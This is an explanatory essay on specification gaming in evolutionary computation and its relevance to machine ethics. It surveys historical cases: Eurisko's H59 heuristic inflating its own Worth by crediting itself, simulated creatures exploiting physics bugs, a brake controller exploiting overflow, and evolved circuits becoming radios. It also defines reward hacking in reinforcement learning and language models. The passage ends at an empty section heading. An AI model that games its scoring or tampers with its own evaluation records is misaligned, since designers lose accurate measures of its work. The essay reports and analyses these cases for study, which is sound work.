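# Specification gaming in evolutionary computation, and why machine ethics did not draw on it

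## Evolutionary search, scoring functions and machine ethics

For several decades, researchers in evolutionary computation and machine ethics both worked on how to control the behaviour of artificial agents, but those in machine ethics hardly used the evidence that evolutionary computation had produced. Researchers in evolutionary computation breed computer programs, robot controllers and simulated creatures by artificial selection, and since the 1980s they have kept finding that their winning candidates scored well in ways nobody had intended. Machine ethics is the study of how to make a program or a robot behave morally, and some of its researchers proposed breeding moral agents by the same method.

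### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that scores a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of practitioners' anecdotes, illustrates this with a legged robot that has to walk. The engineer represents each candidate controller as a string of numbers, called a digital genome, and starts with a population of, say, two hundred random ones. A program then runs every controller and scores it using a rule called the fitness function, which here might be the distance the robot covers before it falls over.

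The program then selects which controllers to copy. Those that carried the robot farther get more copies in the next generation, and the worst get none. The program introduces variation by altering a few numbers at random in each copy, and it may also combine the genomes of two parents. It then scores the new population and repeats the process. Nobody designs the gait. Most random changes make it worse and a few carry the robot a centimetre or two farther, but controllers with the helpful changes get copied more, so the gains accumulate over hundreds of generations.

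Lehman and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that evolution happens wherever there is replication, variation and a difference in fitness, whatever the material. Digital evolution is evolution carried out in software, and researchers run it in two ways. In the first, an engineer writes a fitness function and selection serves the goal it sets, much as a horse breeder mates the fastest horses to produce faster ones. The second, open-ended evolution, has no fitness function or target. Small self-copying programs compete for processor time and memory, and those that copy themselves more successfully become common. Biologists use such systems to study evolution itself. The first kind matters more here because a system can only game a goal that somebody has stated, though programs in open-ended systems can also behave in ways the experimenters did not expect.

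### The score and the outcome behind it

A fitness function expresses a designer's goal as a number, but may not capture it fully. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what the designer wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it in nearly those terms and give the example of a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The researchers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking the blocks takes a good deal of control, and the arm instead learned to turn the red block upside down, which also raises its bottom face.

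Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly, to cover the environment as well as the scoring rule. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk exploited faulty physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. A simulator exploit is specification gaming that exploits a fault in the simulated world or the testing software. The remedy differs from the one in the Lego case. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Finds A Way* that a bad score usually calls for a new score, whereas a bad environment calls for a bug fix or a constraint that everyone had left unstated. They concede that the boundary between the two is fuzzy, because the score and the environment define the task together.

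The Lego arm learned by reinforcement learning rather than evolution. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In systems trained this way, including language models, specification gaming is usually called reward hacking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward function is hackable when optimizing it can lower the true reward. If *S* is a behaviour's score and *V* is its worth to the designer, hacking is possible when there are behaviours *a* and *b* with *S(b)* > *S(a)* but *V(b)* < *V(a)*. According to the textbook, most reward functions in practical use are hackable to some degree by this test.

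The terminology is not quite settled. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what a model learns to exploit during training, and "deployment-time specification gaming" for what a deployed model does with a flawed task. The training may well cause the later behaviour, but a researcher can measure that behaviour without knowing its cause.

### Why selection finds the gap

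Evolutionary search finds gaps between the scoring function and the designer's intent because selection depends only on the score. A candidate that scores higher in an unintended way leaves more copies, just as it would if it had scored higher in the intended way.

This doesn't guarantee that every run will find every loophole. Random variation has to produce the variant first, and a small population bred for a few generations may never do so. Bigger and longer searches are more likely to find loopholes, and so are better algorithms. Krakovna and colleagues note that in reinforcement learning, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would have missed it and ended up closer to what the designer intended. Careful specification therefore becomes more important as the search improves.

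Lehman and colleagues add that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" than doing the job. In the Lego task, for example, a stacked block has its top face above its bottom face, and its bottom face sits squarely on the blue block, but the researchers scored only the height. Every condition that a designer forgets lets more behaviours earn full marks, and these extra behaviours tend to need fewer parts working together. A search that proceeds by small random changes is likely to find them first. Further changes may then improve the score little, because it is already high.

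Designers often can't simply score the real goal. Dharna and colleagues discuss NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface. A program can easily detect that a player has done this, but learning agents do it so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for it alone. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's running score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. Other goals, such as a suitably polite tone in conversation, are hard to express as a number at all.

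### Goodhart's law

Economists had noticed something similar in monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Charles Goodhart's original statement that an observed statistical regularity tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* credits that wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and argues that it can't be right as it stands. Goodhart was one of the international advisers on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have thought that every target spoils its measure.

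The older wording describes evolutionary search better. Before selection starts, a regularity may hold among the existing candidates, for instance that robots with high scores do useful work. Selection then favours any candidates that raise their scores by breaking the regularity, and they fill the population. If no such candidates turn up, the score remains a good measure even when it is the target.

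### Parcels scanned and parcels delivered

In an invented example, a company breeds controllers for delivery robots and scores each one by the number of parcels it scans in a shift, assuming that a robot scans a parcel when it hands it over. Robots that deliver their parcels deliver 8 and score 8. At the start, 1% of the robots have a mutation that makes them scan parcels without delivering any. These robots spend no time driving, so they score 12.

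If each robot leaves copies in proportion to its score and there are no new mutations, scan-only robots that make up a share *p* of one generation will make up 12*p* / (12*p* + 8(1 − *p*)) of the next. The ratio of scan-only to honest robots is therefore multiplied by 12/8, or 1.5, every generation. It starts at 1 to 99, so after *n* generations it is 1.5ⁿ/99. Scan-only robots become the majority when 1.5ⁿ exceeds 99, which first happens at *n* = 12.

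| Generation | Scan-only robots | Average score | Average parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 8.04 | 7.92 |
| 5 | 7% | 8.28 | 7.43 |
| 11 | 47% | 9.87 | 4.27 |
| 12 | 57% | 10.27 | 3.46 |
| 20 | 97% | 11.88 | 0.23 |

Over twenty generations, a manager who looks only at the score sees it rise steadily by nearly half and misses that deliveries fall almost to zero. Both columns seem to barely change in the first five generations, and an inspector who watched ten randomly chosen robots in generation 5 would have about an even chance of seeing no scan-only robots.

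How quickly scan-only robots spread depends on the scores and the selection rule. If scanning without delivering earned 9 instead of 12, their odds would grow by a factor of only 1.125 a generation, and they would need 40 generations to become the majority. Harsher selection speeds up the spread. Many engineers copy the top-scoring half of the population twice and discard the rest, which doubles the share of scan-only robots each generation, from 1% to 64% in six generations. A new exploit can also disappear by chance. A single scan-only robot in a large population leaves 1.5 copies on average, and if the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, its line dies out about four times in ten. But mutation can produce another scan-only robot later, so the exploit can still spread after an early loss.

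### Machine ethics and its two approaches

Machine ethics studies how to give artificial agents the capacity to behave morally. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) use the term "artificial moral agent" for a program or robot that takes moral considerations into account when it acts. They postpone the question of whether such a machine would be a moral agent in the full sense, with intentions and free will, and ask how to make it act as if it were one. A good chess computer wins games and a good robotic vacuum cleaner cleans floors, but moral goodness is harder to specify. For example, a household robot might have to decide whether to rush to help a stranger when doing so would delay its owner's chores.

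Allen and colleagues describe a top-down approach, in which the designer programs an ethical theory or a set of rules into the agent, which uses it to rank its options. They mention philosophical as well as technical difficulties with this approach. Moral principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none, and the consequences of an act never end, so no computer could add them all up. In the bottom-up approach, moral behaviour emerges through learning or evolution. Allen and colleagues list genetic algorithms, a common type of evolutionary algorithm, among its methods. Wallach (2007), who later wrote the book *Moral Machines* with Allen, reasoned that if natural selection hardwired some of our moral propensities, researchers may be able to evolve them again in artificial life. Wallach also warned that evolving any complex agent inside a computer is difficult.

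Anyone who breeds moral agents towards a set goal needs a fitness function for moral behaviour, so the bottom-up approach runs into the parcel problem. Allen and colleagues came close to identifying this problem when they wrote that engineers are good at building systems for "well-specified tasks" and that moral behaviour has no clear specification. But they attributed the lack of a specification to disagreement about morals, which is a real but different obstacle. The parcel company had no doubt about what a delivery is, and its score still failed to measure deliveries correctly.

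*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a task that can be used to compare designs. A robot must carry a package across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the river and will drown unless the robot pulls them out, and the robot can also knock them in by colliding with them. In a rule-based design, a supervisor program blocks forbidden actions and ranks the duties when they conflict. In a reward-based design, the robot loses points for pushing someone in and gains points for a rescue. It learns from experience how to behave, but someone has already decided how many points each outcome is worth. If those values were chosen carelessly, the robot could gain points by causing harm. For example, if a rescue earned 10 points and a push lost 5, the robot would gain 5 points each time it knocked someone into the water and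 then rescued them.

### Computer ethics and AI alignment

Computer ethics deals with what people do with computers, and its core concerns include privacy, security and digital rights. Allen and colleagues describe machine ethics as extending this field to what the machines themselves do.

Machine ethics is harder to separate from AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Alignment researchers often state their goal as consistency with human values, which sounds like ethics, and *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) even sorts alignment methods into top-down and bottom-up. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish the fields by what they combine. Machine ethicists typically combine moral considerations, and the uncertainty about them, into a verdict on an action,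 while alignment researchers tend to combine the views of many people. Baum and Slavkovik argue that polling people only moves the moral question into the choice of how to combine the answers, where it is often hidden.

A robot can do exactly what its owner intends and still act wrongly, for example by helping its owner commit a burglary. The scan-only robots had a more basic fault, since they didn't make the deliveries the company wanted. Machine ethics covers questions such as whether a robot that does deliver should stop for a man who has collapsed in the road. But an engineer who tries to answer such a question by training or evolving the robot has to score its conduct, and the robot may then score well without acting as the engineer intended, as the parcel company's robots did.

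## Exploits in print before machine ethics took shape, 1983 to 2002

Whether machine ethicists ignored the evidence depends partly on when it appeared. Many people know the classic stories of evolved exploits from the collection that Lehman and colleagues published in 2018, when some of the events were more than twenty years old. An outsider in 2002 had no such collection, but several researchers had already described exploits in print, some in detail. Others had published only the precautions they took, and the stories behind them came out later.

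### Eurisko's credit-taking rule

In *EURISKO* (1983), Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, described a program for discovering new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb. It stored every concept and heuristic as a record with named fields. One field, Worth, was a number between 0 and 1,000 that rated how useful the item had been so far. The program adjusted this number as results came in and, other things being equal, chose to run the heuristics with higher Worth. Because heuristics were also records, they could modify one another and produce new heuristics.

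Eurisko scored its candidates, built variants of the better ones and repeated the cycle, and Lenat called one of its longest runs a "heuristically-guided evolution process". It wasn't strictly an evolutionary algorithm, because stored rules, rather than chance, guided most of the changes.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues couldn't see why it scored so high until they monitored it closely. Whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so its Worth rose with other rules' successes. Lenat had meant Worth to track usefulness, but H59 raised its own by changing the records from which the program calculated it.

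The problem was harder to fix than to diagnose, because Eurisko's rules had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard that Lenat might add. He settled on a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify. He was lucky with another rogue rule, which was to delete all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible, since it was one of the first rules that Eurisko selected for deletion.

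Lenat published all this in 1983 in *Artificial Intelligence*, one of the field's main journals. His account includes the score, the mechanism and the fix. It is the earliest of the cases here and one of the clearest.

The same article describes loophole-hunting that Lenat welcomed. In 1981 he entered Eurisko in a national tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of futuristic warships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a conventional starting fleet of about twenty large ships. The program then altered the fleets and simulated battles between them, often overnight. In the mornings he deleted rules that looked wrong and rewarded those he liked. They won the tournament, and Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%.

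The winning fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with small weapons. Some of its strengths came from oddities in the rules. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and put 101 people aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The fleet also contained a tiny ship so agile that no normal enemy could hit it. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and the fight could then start again. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who did some calculations and surrendered.

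Lenat conceded that the program had found "unrealistic loopholes" and little that would help a real navy. This didn't trouble him, because his goal was to win the tournament. The chagrined organisers prohibited repairs the following year, but Eurisko won again with a different fleet. The fleet did what Lenat wanted and frustrated the people who had written the rules, whereas H59 was of no use to anyone. Whether a result counts as specification gaming depends on whose purpose the specification was supposed to express, a difficulty that recurs in the later cases.

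### Karl Sims's falling creatures

Karl Sims, who worked at the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, bred simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, evolving each creature's body together with the network that controlled its muscles. He typically used populations of 300, kept the best fifth of each generation and ran each evolution for 50 to 100 generations. His web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, lists two technical papers from 1994, one for a computer graphics conference and one for an artificial life conference. The creatures that made the work famous swim, crawl and fight over a green cube.

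According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's first attempts to evolve walking scored each creature on its average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. The population evolved into tall, rigid bodies that toppled over. Some turned somersaults as they landed, which kept them moving for longer.

Taller bodies scored higher because they moved farther when they fell. If a pole ten metres tall falls while its foot stays in place, its centre of mass moves five metres sideways. Averaged over ten seconds, that is half a metre per second, and a pole twice as tall scores twice as much. A change to one or two numbers in the genome makes a body taller, while walking requires several limbs to push in the right order, and a clumsy early walker would have covered less ground than a falling pole.

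In the 1994 papers, Sims mentioned falling over only as something to prevent. The graphics paper notes that on land it can be necessary to keep creatures from reaching high speeds just by falling. Sims therefore ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go, and then started measuring. For the contests over the cube, Sims placed each creature behind an imaginary plane that sloped up and away from the cube, so that taller creatures had to start farther back. According to the artificial life paper, this discourages the "inelegant strategy" of falling onto the cube.

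A careful reader in 1994 could therefore have learned that creatures might fall instead of walking, and how to prevent it. Neither paper says that whole populations had evolved to fall, and the tall bodies and somersaults come from the 2018 account. Other scoring rules also look like precautions. Swimmers were scored on their distance from the starting point, so circling was useless, and the last part of the test counted for more, so a single strong push at the start helped less. Sims didn't report whether any swimmers had evolved to circle or to rely on one push.

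### Free energy from a numerical error

A physics simulator advances time in small steps. The simplest way, the Euler method, treats the velocity and force at the start of each step as constant until the step ends. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims's simulator first used this method, which worked well enough for ordinary movement. But some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small parts of their bodies very fast, and the method's errors accumulated, driving them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

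An idealised case shows where the energy came from. Suppose that a body part swings back and forth without friction, like a weight on a spring. Its position is *x*, its velocity is *v* and its acceleration is −ω²*x*, where ω sets the pace: one full swing takes 2π/ω seconds. With a step of length Δt, the Euler method computes the new position and velocity as

*x*′ = *x* + *v*Δt

*v*′ = *v* − ω²*x*Δt

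For a part of unit mass, the energy is *E* = ½(*v*² + ω²*x*²), and in real physics it stays constant. If one puts the new values into the same formula, the terms that contain the product *xv* cancel, and what remains is

*E*′ = *E*(1 + ω²Δt²)

The energy grows at every step. On a graph of *v* against ω*x*, the true motion follows a circle, but the Euler method moves in a straight line along the tangent, so it always ends slightly outside the circle. The next step starts from there, so the gains compound.

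With a step of a hundredth of a second, one second of motion takes a hundred steps:

| ω | Time for one swing | Energy multiplied at each step by | Energy multiplied in one second by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 s | 1.0004 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 1.3 s | 1.0025 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.63 s | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.31 s | 1.04 | 50 |

A slow paddler gains about 4% in a second, which drag from the water could easily remove. A part that swings ten times as fast gains about fiftyfold. Selection for speed then favours twitching, because the simulator adds energy that the creature's muscles did not produce.

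Small parts also had more force available per unit of mass, because Sims limited the force at a joint in proportion to the cross-section of the parts it connected, while a part's mass grew with its volume. Halving all of a part's dimensions doubled this ratio, so smaller parts could reverse direction more quickly.

Shorter steps reduce the error without removing it. If Δt is halved, the energy of the fastest part in the table still grows about sevenfold in a second, and the simulation takes twice as long. By his 1994 papers, Sims was using a better method, fourth-order Runge–Kutta, which samples the forces several times within each step and adjusts the step length to keep the estimated error small. Even with a fixed step of a hundredth of a second, a standard method of this order would change that part's energy by less than 0.01 per cent in a second.

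The other fault concerned collisions. According to Lehman and colleagues, creatures that Sims was breeding to jump could knock the corners of two of their body parts together and trigger an error that threw them into the air. The 1994 papers describe neither this bug nor the twitching swimmers. However, the literary scholar Katherine Hayles described what may well be the same exploit in 1999. She wrote that some of Sims's creatures moved by hitting themselves with their own paddles, which worked because of a bug in how the simulated world handled momentum.

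Sims stated the general lesson in almost identical words in both papers. Bugs that leak energy, and even rounding errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". Sims added that letting the creatures find the bugs was a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, but not necessarily the most practical one. "Inevitably" is too strong, because a search can miss a loophole, but the warning is explicit and easy to understand without knowing the mathematics. The genetic programming bibliography that Langdon compiles quotes it.

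### Robert Feldt's aircraft brake

Robert Feldt encountered another kind of simulator fault in 1997, while evolving control software for the braking gear on an aircraft carrier. A landing aircraft hooks a cable, and the system slows it by applying pressure to two drums attached to the cable. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the hook, the cable, the airframe or the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but Lehman and colleagues report that nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

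Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator's physics. The controllers had exploited an overflow in the force calculation. A computer that sets aside a fixed amount of memory for a number can't store one that is too large, and the value may roll over to zero. A 16-bit counter at 65,535, for example, goes back to 0 when 1 is added. Feldt's controllers created a force so large that the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force meant zero stress, which the fitness function scored as perfect.

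The exploit defeated the designer's purpose, since a controller that would have wrecked a real aircraft scored as the gentlest possible one. Lehman and colleagues credit the episode with leading Feldt to propose that engineers use evolution to find software bugs and refine their own requirements, and they describe his publications on this as important early work in what became search-based software engineering. Their account of the overflow dates from 2018, so it is good evidence that the exploit happened in 1997 but weaker evidence that an outsider could have read about it by 2002.

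### Adrian Thompson's tone-discriminating circuit

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved electronic circuits by testing candidates on a physical chip instead of in simulation. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes his experiment with a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells change their functions and connections when a computer loads new bits into its memory. A genome of 1,800 bits configured a ten-by-ten block of cells in one corner of the chip. For each candidate, a desktop computer loaded the bits and measured what the circuit did.

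The circuit had to tell two tones apart, settling at one output voltage when the input was a square wave of 1,000 cycles a second and at another when it was 10,000 cycles a second. An engineer would normally use a clock, or resistors and capacitors, to measure time, but Thompson supplied neither. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while each wave cycle lasts about five orders of magnitude longer, and many people thought that a hundred such cells could not do the job.

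Thompson scored each circuit on five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order. During a burst, a separate device added up the output voltage. The fitness was proportional to

|*k*₁ × (sum of the five low-tone readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the five high-tone readings)|

so a circuit scored well if its average output differed between the tones, in whichever direction. The two constants were there to close a loophole. With both set to 1, a circuit that merely connected its input to its output earned a small score, because the measuring device responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. Evolution then got stuck on these useless circuits. Thompson adjusted the constants until a plain wire scored zero, and explained in the article why this was necessary. It is a minor case of specification gaming, with its remedy, in print in 1996.

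The scoring also had to be gradual. In earlier experiments, Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, and evolution made no progress because a slightly better circuit scored no higher.

The population had fifty members and each test took about five seconds, so the run of 5,000 generations lasted between two and three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant voltage whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one more or less copied the input to the output. Around generation 3,500, the oscilloscope showed the behaviour Thompson wanted, apart from rare spikes that disappeared by about generation 4,100.

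Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every path by which a cell could affect the output, which eliminated about half of the cells. Next, a program fixed the output of one cell at a time and left it fixed if the circuit still performed as well as before. Fixing some cells made the circuit perform worse even though they had no connected path to its output. These cells must have influenced the circuit by some means other than the ordinary wiring, probably through very local interactions with neighbouring components.

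Engineers use the cells of such a chip as switches that are either on or off. Electrically, the cells are groups of transistors whose voltages vary continuously, and the fitness function did not prevent evolution from exploiting this. The evolved circuit was full of feedback loops that a digital designer would avoid. Such a circuit is tied to one chip and a range of temperatures because it depends on small electrical delays that vary with both. Thompson had scored every candidate on a single chip, so the fitness function did not reward circuits for working on a second chip or in a much hotter room.

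Thompson's circuit was still a legitimate solution, because it distinguished the tones as required and his declared aim was to let evolution use the physical behaviour of silicon freely. A manufacturer who wanted to load the same configuration into thousands of chips would have needed a different test. Writers who list the circuit alongside Feldt's brake therefore conflate two kinds of surprise. The score was inaccurate in Feldt's case but accurate in Thompson's, where only the means were unexpected.

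### Bird and Layzell's radio

A single set of experiments with transistors produced both kinds of surprise. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Paul Layzell's attempts to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal by itself. It was meant to run at 25,000 cycles a second without capacitors. Layzell had built a board of programmable switches that could connect ten transistors in any arrangement, and each candidate again ran as a physical circuit.

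A random tangle of transistors almost never oscillates. When Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of an oscillation, evolution had nothing to start from, so he decided to reward a strong output even if it was just noise. The resulting fitness function had two parts. If the measured frequency *f* was 60 cycles a second or less, a circuit scored its output amplitude *a*. Above that it scored

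*a* + *k*(*f*min/*f*max)(*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|)

where *k* is a constant, and *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest frequencies among twenty samples. The last bracket is largest when the circuit hits the target, and the ratio before it is largest when the frequency holds steady. The twenty samples together covered two thousandths of a second.

Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators that came within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but on an oscilloscope they showed only a weak and rapidly fluctuating signal. They were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory rather than oscillating, and these waves were steady enough over two thousandths of a second to earn a good score. A long printed track on the board served as the aerial. It led to an open switch with an extremely high resistance, and the circuits had become so sensitive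 that in many cases the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near them.

The radios scored well but failed at Layzell's original goal. *The Evolved Radio* treats them as a success of another kind. Its subject is how evolution produces new sense organs, such as the bones of the mammalian ear, which were once part of the jaw and, before that, of the gills. Bird and Layzell argued that their circuit was only the second device to have acquired a sensor in a comparable way, after an electrochemical "ear" that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. They also argued that no simulation could easily have done this, because a programmer has to decide in advance which features of the world to include, while a real laboratory already contains all of its features, including radio waves.

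The successful circuits also had hidden dependencies. Some oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30%. In Layzell's earlier experiments, circuits had come to rely on the oscilloscope he was using to observe them and stopped working when he disconnected it. Like Thompson's circuit, these met the scoring criteria, but only under conditions that had held throughout the testing and that nobody had thought to write down.

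Bird and Layzell reported all of this in 2002, including that the radio emerged because the fitness function rewarded amplifiers even when their output was noise. Among the cases from the 1990s and just after, only theirs was published with both the flawed fitness function and its result explained, so readers did not need a later anecdote to fill in either one.

### Coverage outside the research literature

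People who didn't read technical papers could also have come across several of these cases. The journalist George Johnson told the story of H59 for a general audience in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), a year after Lenat's article. He wrote that the heuristic "had learned how to cheat" and explained, in terms that require no computer science, that it looked for the new concepts with the highest values and entered its own name as their creator.

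Sims's creatures appeared on American public television in 1994, in an episode of *Scientific American Frontiers*. A 1997 magazine feature, *Creatures from primordial silicone*, presented the task in Thompson's experiment as one that had looked impossible for a human designer. In September 2002 the weblog Boing Boing covered the radio under the headline *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio*, and quoted Bird's guess that "one sudden key mutation" had let the circuits pick up radio frequencies.

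Popular writers thus tended to present the hardware cases as feats of ingenuity. This was fair for Thompson's circuit, but in the radio's case it gave readers little reason to think about badly chosen scores. Johnson's readers had a better chance of seeing the problem, since cheating implies getting around a rule.

The technical literature was scattered, too. Lenat's article appeared in an artificial intelligence journal and Sims's papers in the proceedings of graphics and artificial life conferences, while Thompson, Bird and Layzell wrote about the evolution of hardware. They had no common name for what they had seen. Lenat wrote of "finessing" the evaluation mechanism, Sims of bugs and energy leaks, and Bird and Layzell of novel sensors. Someone who found one of these in a library catalogue would have had no obvious search term for finding the others.

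## How evolutionary computation guarded against exploits, 1995 to 2013

Researchers who evolved robot controllers did settle on a name for their version of the problem. They called the loss of performance when a controller evolved in simulation runs on a real robot the "reality gap". It was hard to overlook because a controller that had scored well in simulation would visibly fail on the robot, for example by driving it into a wall. From the mid-1990s, these researchers published methods for preventing such failures and tested those methods on real robots.

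### Noise in the simulator

Most of them needed simulators because testing thousands of candidates on a real machine takes too long. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment in which evolving collision-free driving on a small wheeled robot for 100 generations took 65 hours. Real robots also drain their batteries and break down. But every simulator is inaccurate somewhere, and *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) explains why this harms evolution more than engineers. Engineers usually sense where a simulator is unreliable and avoid designs that depend on those parts, but selection by score alone cannot avoid such designs.

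One proposed remedy was to add random noise to the simulation. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this at the University of Sussex in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), using the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors. They built a simulator from measurements of the real robot and evolved controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. The simulated sensors and motors had no noise, as much noise as the real ones, or twice as much. They ran each combination of task and noise level five times, for thirty runs in all. They then loaded the evolved controllers onto the real robot and scored out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

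| Noise in the simulator | Average match, avoiding obstacles | Average match, seeking the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

These figures are rough, because each average covers only five runs and the researchers judged the runs themselves. Two of the failures are more informative, because the researchers worked out what had gone wrong. One controller, evolved without noise, circled the room by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off course and hit objects on the side where its controller could not detect them.

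The other controller came from the simulator with double noise. It steered by two light sensors, one on each side. When the robot directly faced the lamp, both sensors received too little light to drive the wheels forward. In simulation, the extra noise raised both readings often enough to keep the robot moving. The real sensors were less noisy, so the robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall. A controller can come to depend on noise that is present in every trial, just as it can on any other feature of the simulation.

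Advice of this kind became common. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* recommends basing the simulator on data from the physical robot, adding noise to its sensors and motors, and calibrating it with tests on the robot. Some researchers also finished the evolution on the real machine. Jakobi and colleagues describe an earlier project whose controllers transferred badly from simulation but became robust after a few more generations on a real Khepera robot.

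### Jakobi's minimal simulations

By 1997 Jakobi was arguing that the gap could be closed by modelling very little and making everything else in the simulator too unreliable for a controller to use. This was nearly the opposite of the obvious approach, which is to make the simulator more accurate. Jakobi's method has three steps.

1. The designer picks the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are enough for the task, and models those. Jakobi calls them the base set.
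2. The simulator also needs features with no basis in reality, just to be complete enough to run. Jakobi calls these implementation aspects. The designer varies each of them at random from trial to trial, so that a controller that relies on one will do well in some trials and badly in others.
3. The designer varies the base set slightly as well, since the model of it is never exact. Too little variation leaves controllers that fail on the real robot, and with too much, no good controllers evolve at all.

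A controller's fitness is its average score over several trials, so selection favours controllers that succeed under every variation. The variation has to occur between trials, because a controller can evolve to rely on variation that occurs only within them, as the doubled noise of 1995 did.

Jakobi first tried this on a memory task for the Khepera. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on its left or right, and at a T-junction had to turn towards the side where the light had been. The simulator had two separate straight corridors instead of a T-junction. When the robot had gone far enough down one, the program rotated it ninety degrees and put it in the middle of the other. The robot then had a wall ahead and open corridor on both sides, as at a real junction, but it also had a wall behind it, where a real maze would have the corridor it had just left.

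That wall was an implementation aspect. Whenever the infrared sensors picked up the false stretch, they returned high readings in some trials, low ones in others and random ones in the rest, so only controllers that ignored it succeeded. Jakobi also randomised the width of the corridors (13 to 23 cm), the lengths of the first corridor and its lit section, and the robot's starting direction. The base set consisted of how the wheels responded to motor signals, how the infrared sensors responded to a plain corridor wall, and how the light sensors responded to a lamp. Jakobi modelled even these crudely, in a program of about 300 lines.

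Evolving a good controller took around 1,000 generations, or four hours on a workstation. The same number of tests on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi then ran one evolved controller on a real Khepera robot sixty times, in corridors of three widths, and the robot turned the right way every time. The narrowest was 11 cm wide, outside the range Jakobi had simulated.

A harder experiment used a camera-carrying robot suspended from a gantry, which had to approach a white triangle on a black wall and avoid a white square. Earlier researchers had evolved controllers for this task on the real robot, but these worked only about 80% of the time in the right lighting and failed completely under flashing lamps. Jakobi's simulator used a brightness scale from 0 to 15. A camera pixel pointing at the bare wall returned a value from 0 to 13, and one pointing at a shape returned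 14 or 15. The method for generating values within those ranges changed from trial to trial, and pixels pointing at the floor or ceiling could return any value. Under the flashing lamps, the evolved controller reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials.

The comparison with the earlier controllers isn't quite fair. Jakobi started with the same kind of neural network and genetic algorithm but replaced both after repeated runs produced nothing reliable, so some of the improvement may come from the new networks. The 195 successes are still strong evidence that controllers evolved in a very crude simulator can work on a real robot.

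The weak point is step 2, because designers can only randomise the features they have noticed. Jakobi conceded that implementation aspects can be "subtle and hard to spot". Designers would not randomise an unknown bug, like the collision error that threw Sims's creatures into the air, so it would work the same way in every trial. Mouret and colleagues add that Jakobi gave no general method for deciding what to randomise or by how much, so each new simulator needs a lot of trial and error. They consider this especially hard for legged robots, though Jakobi did evolve walking for an eight-legged one.

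### The transferability approach

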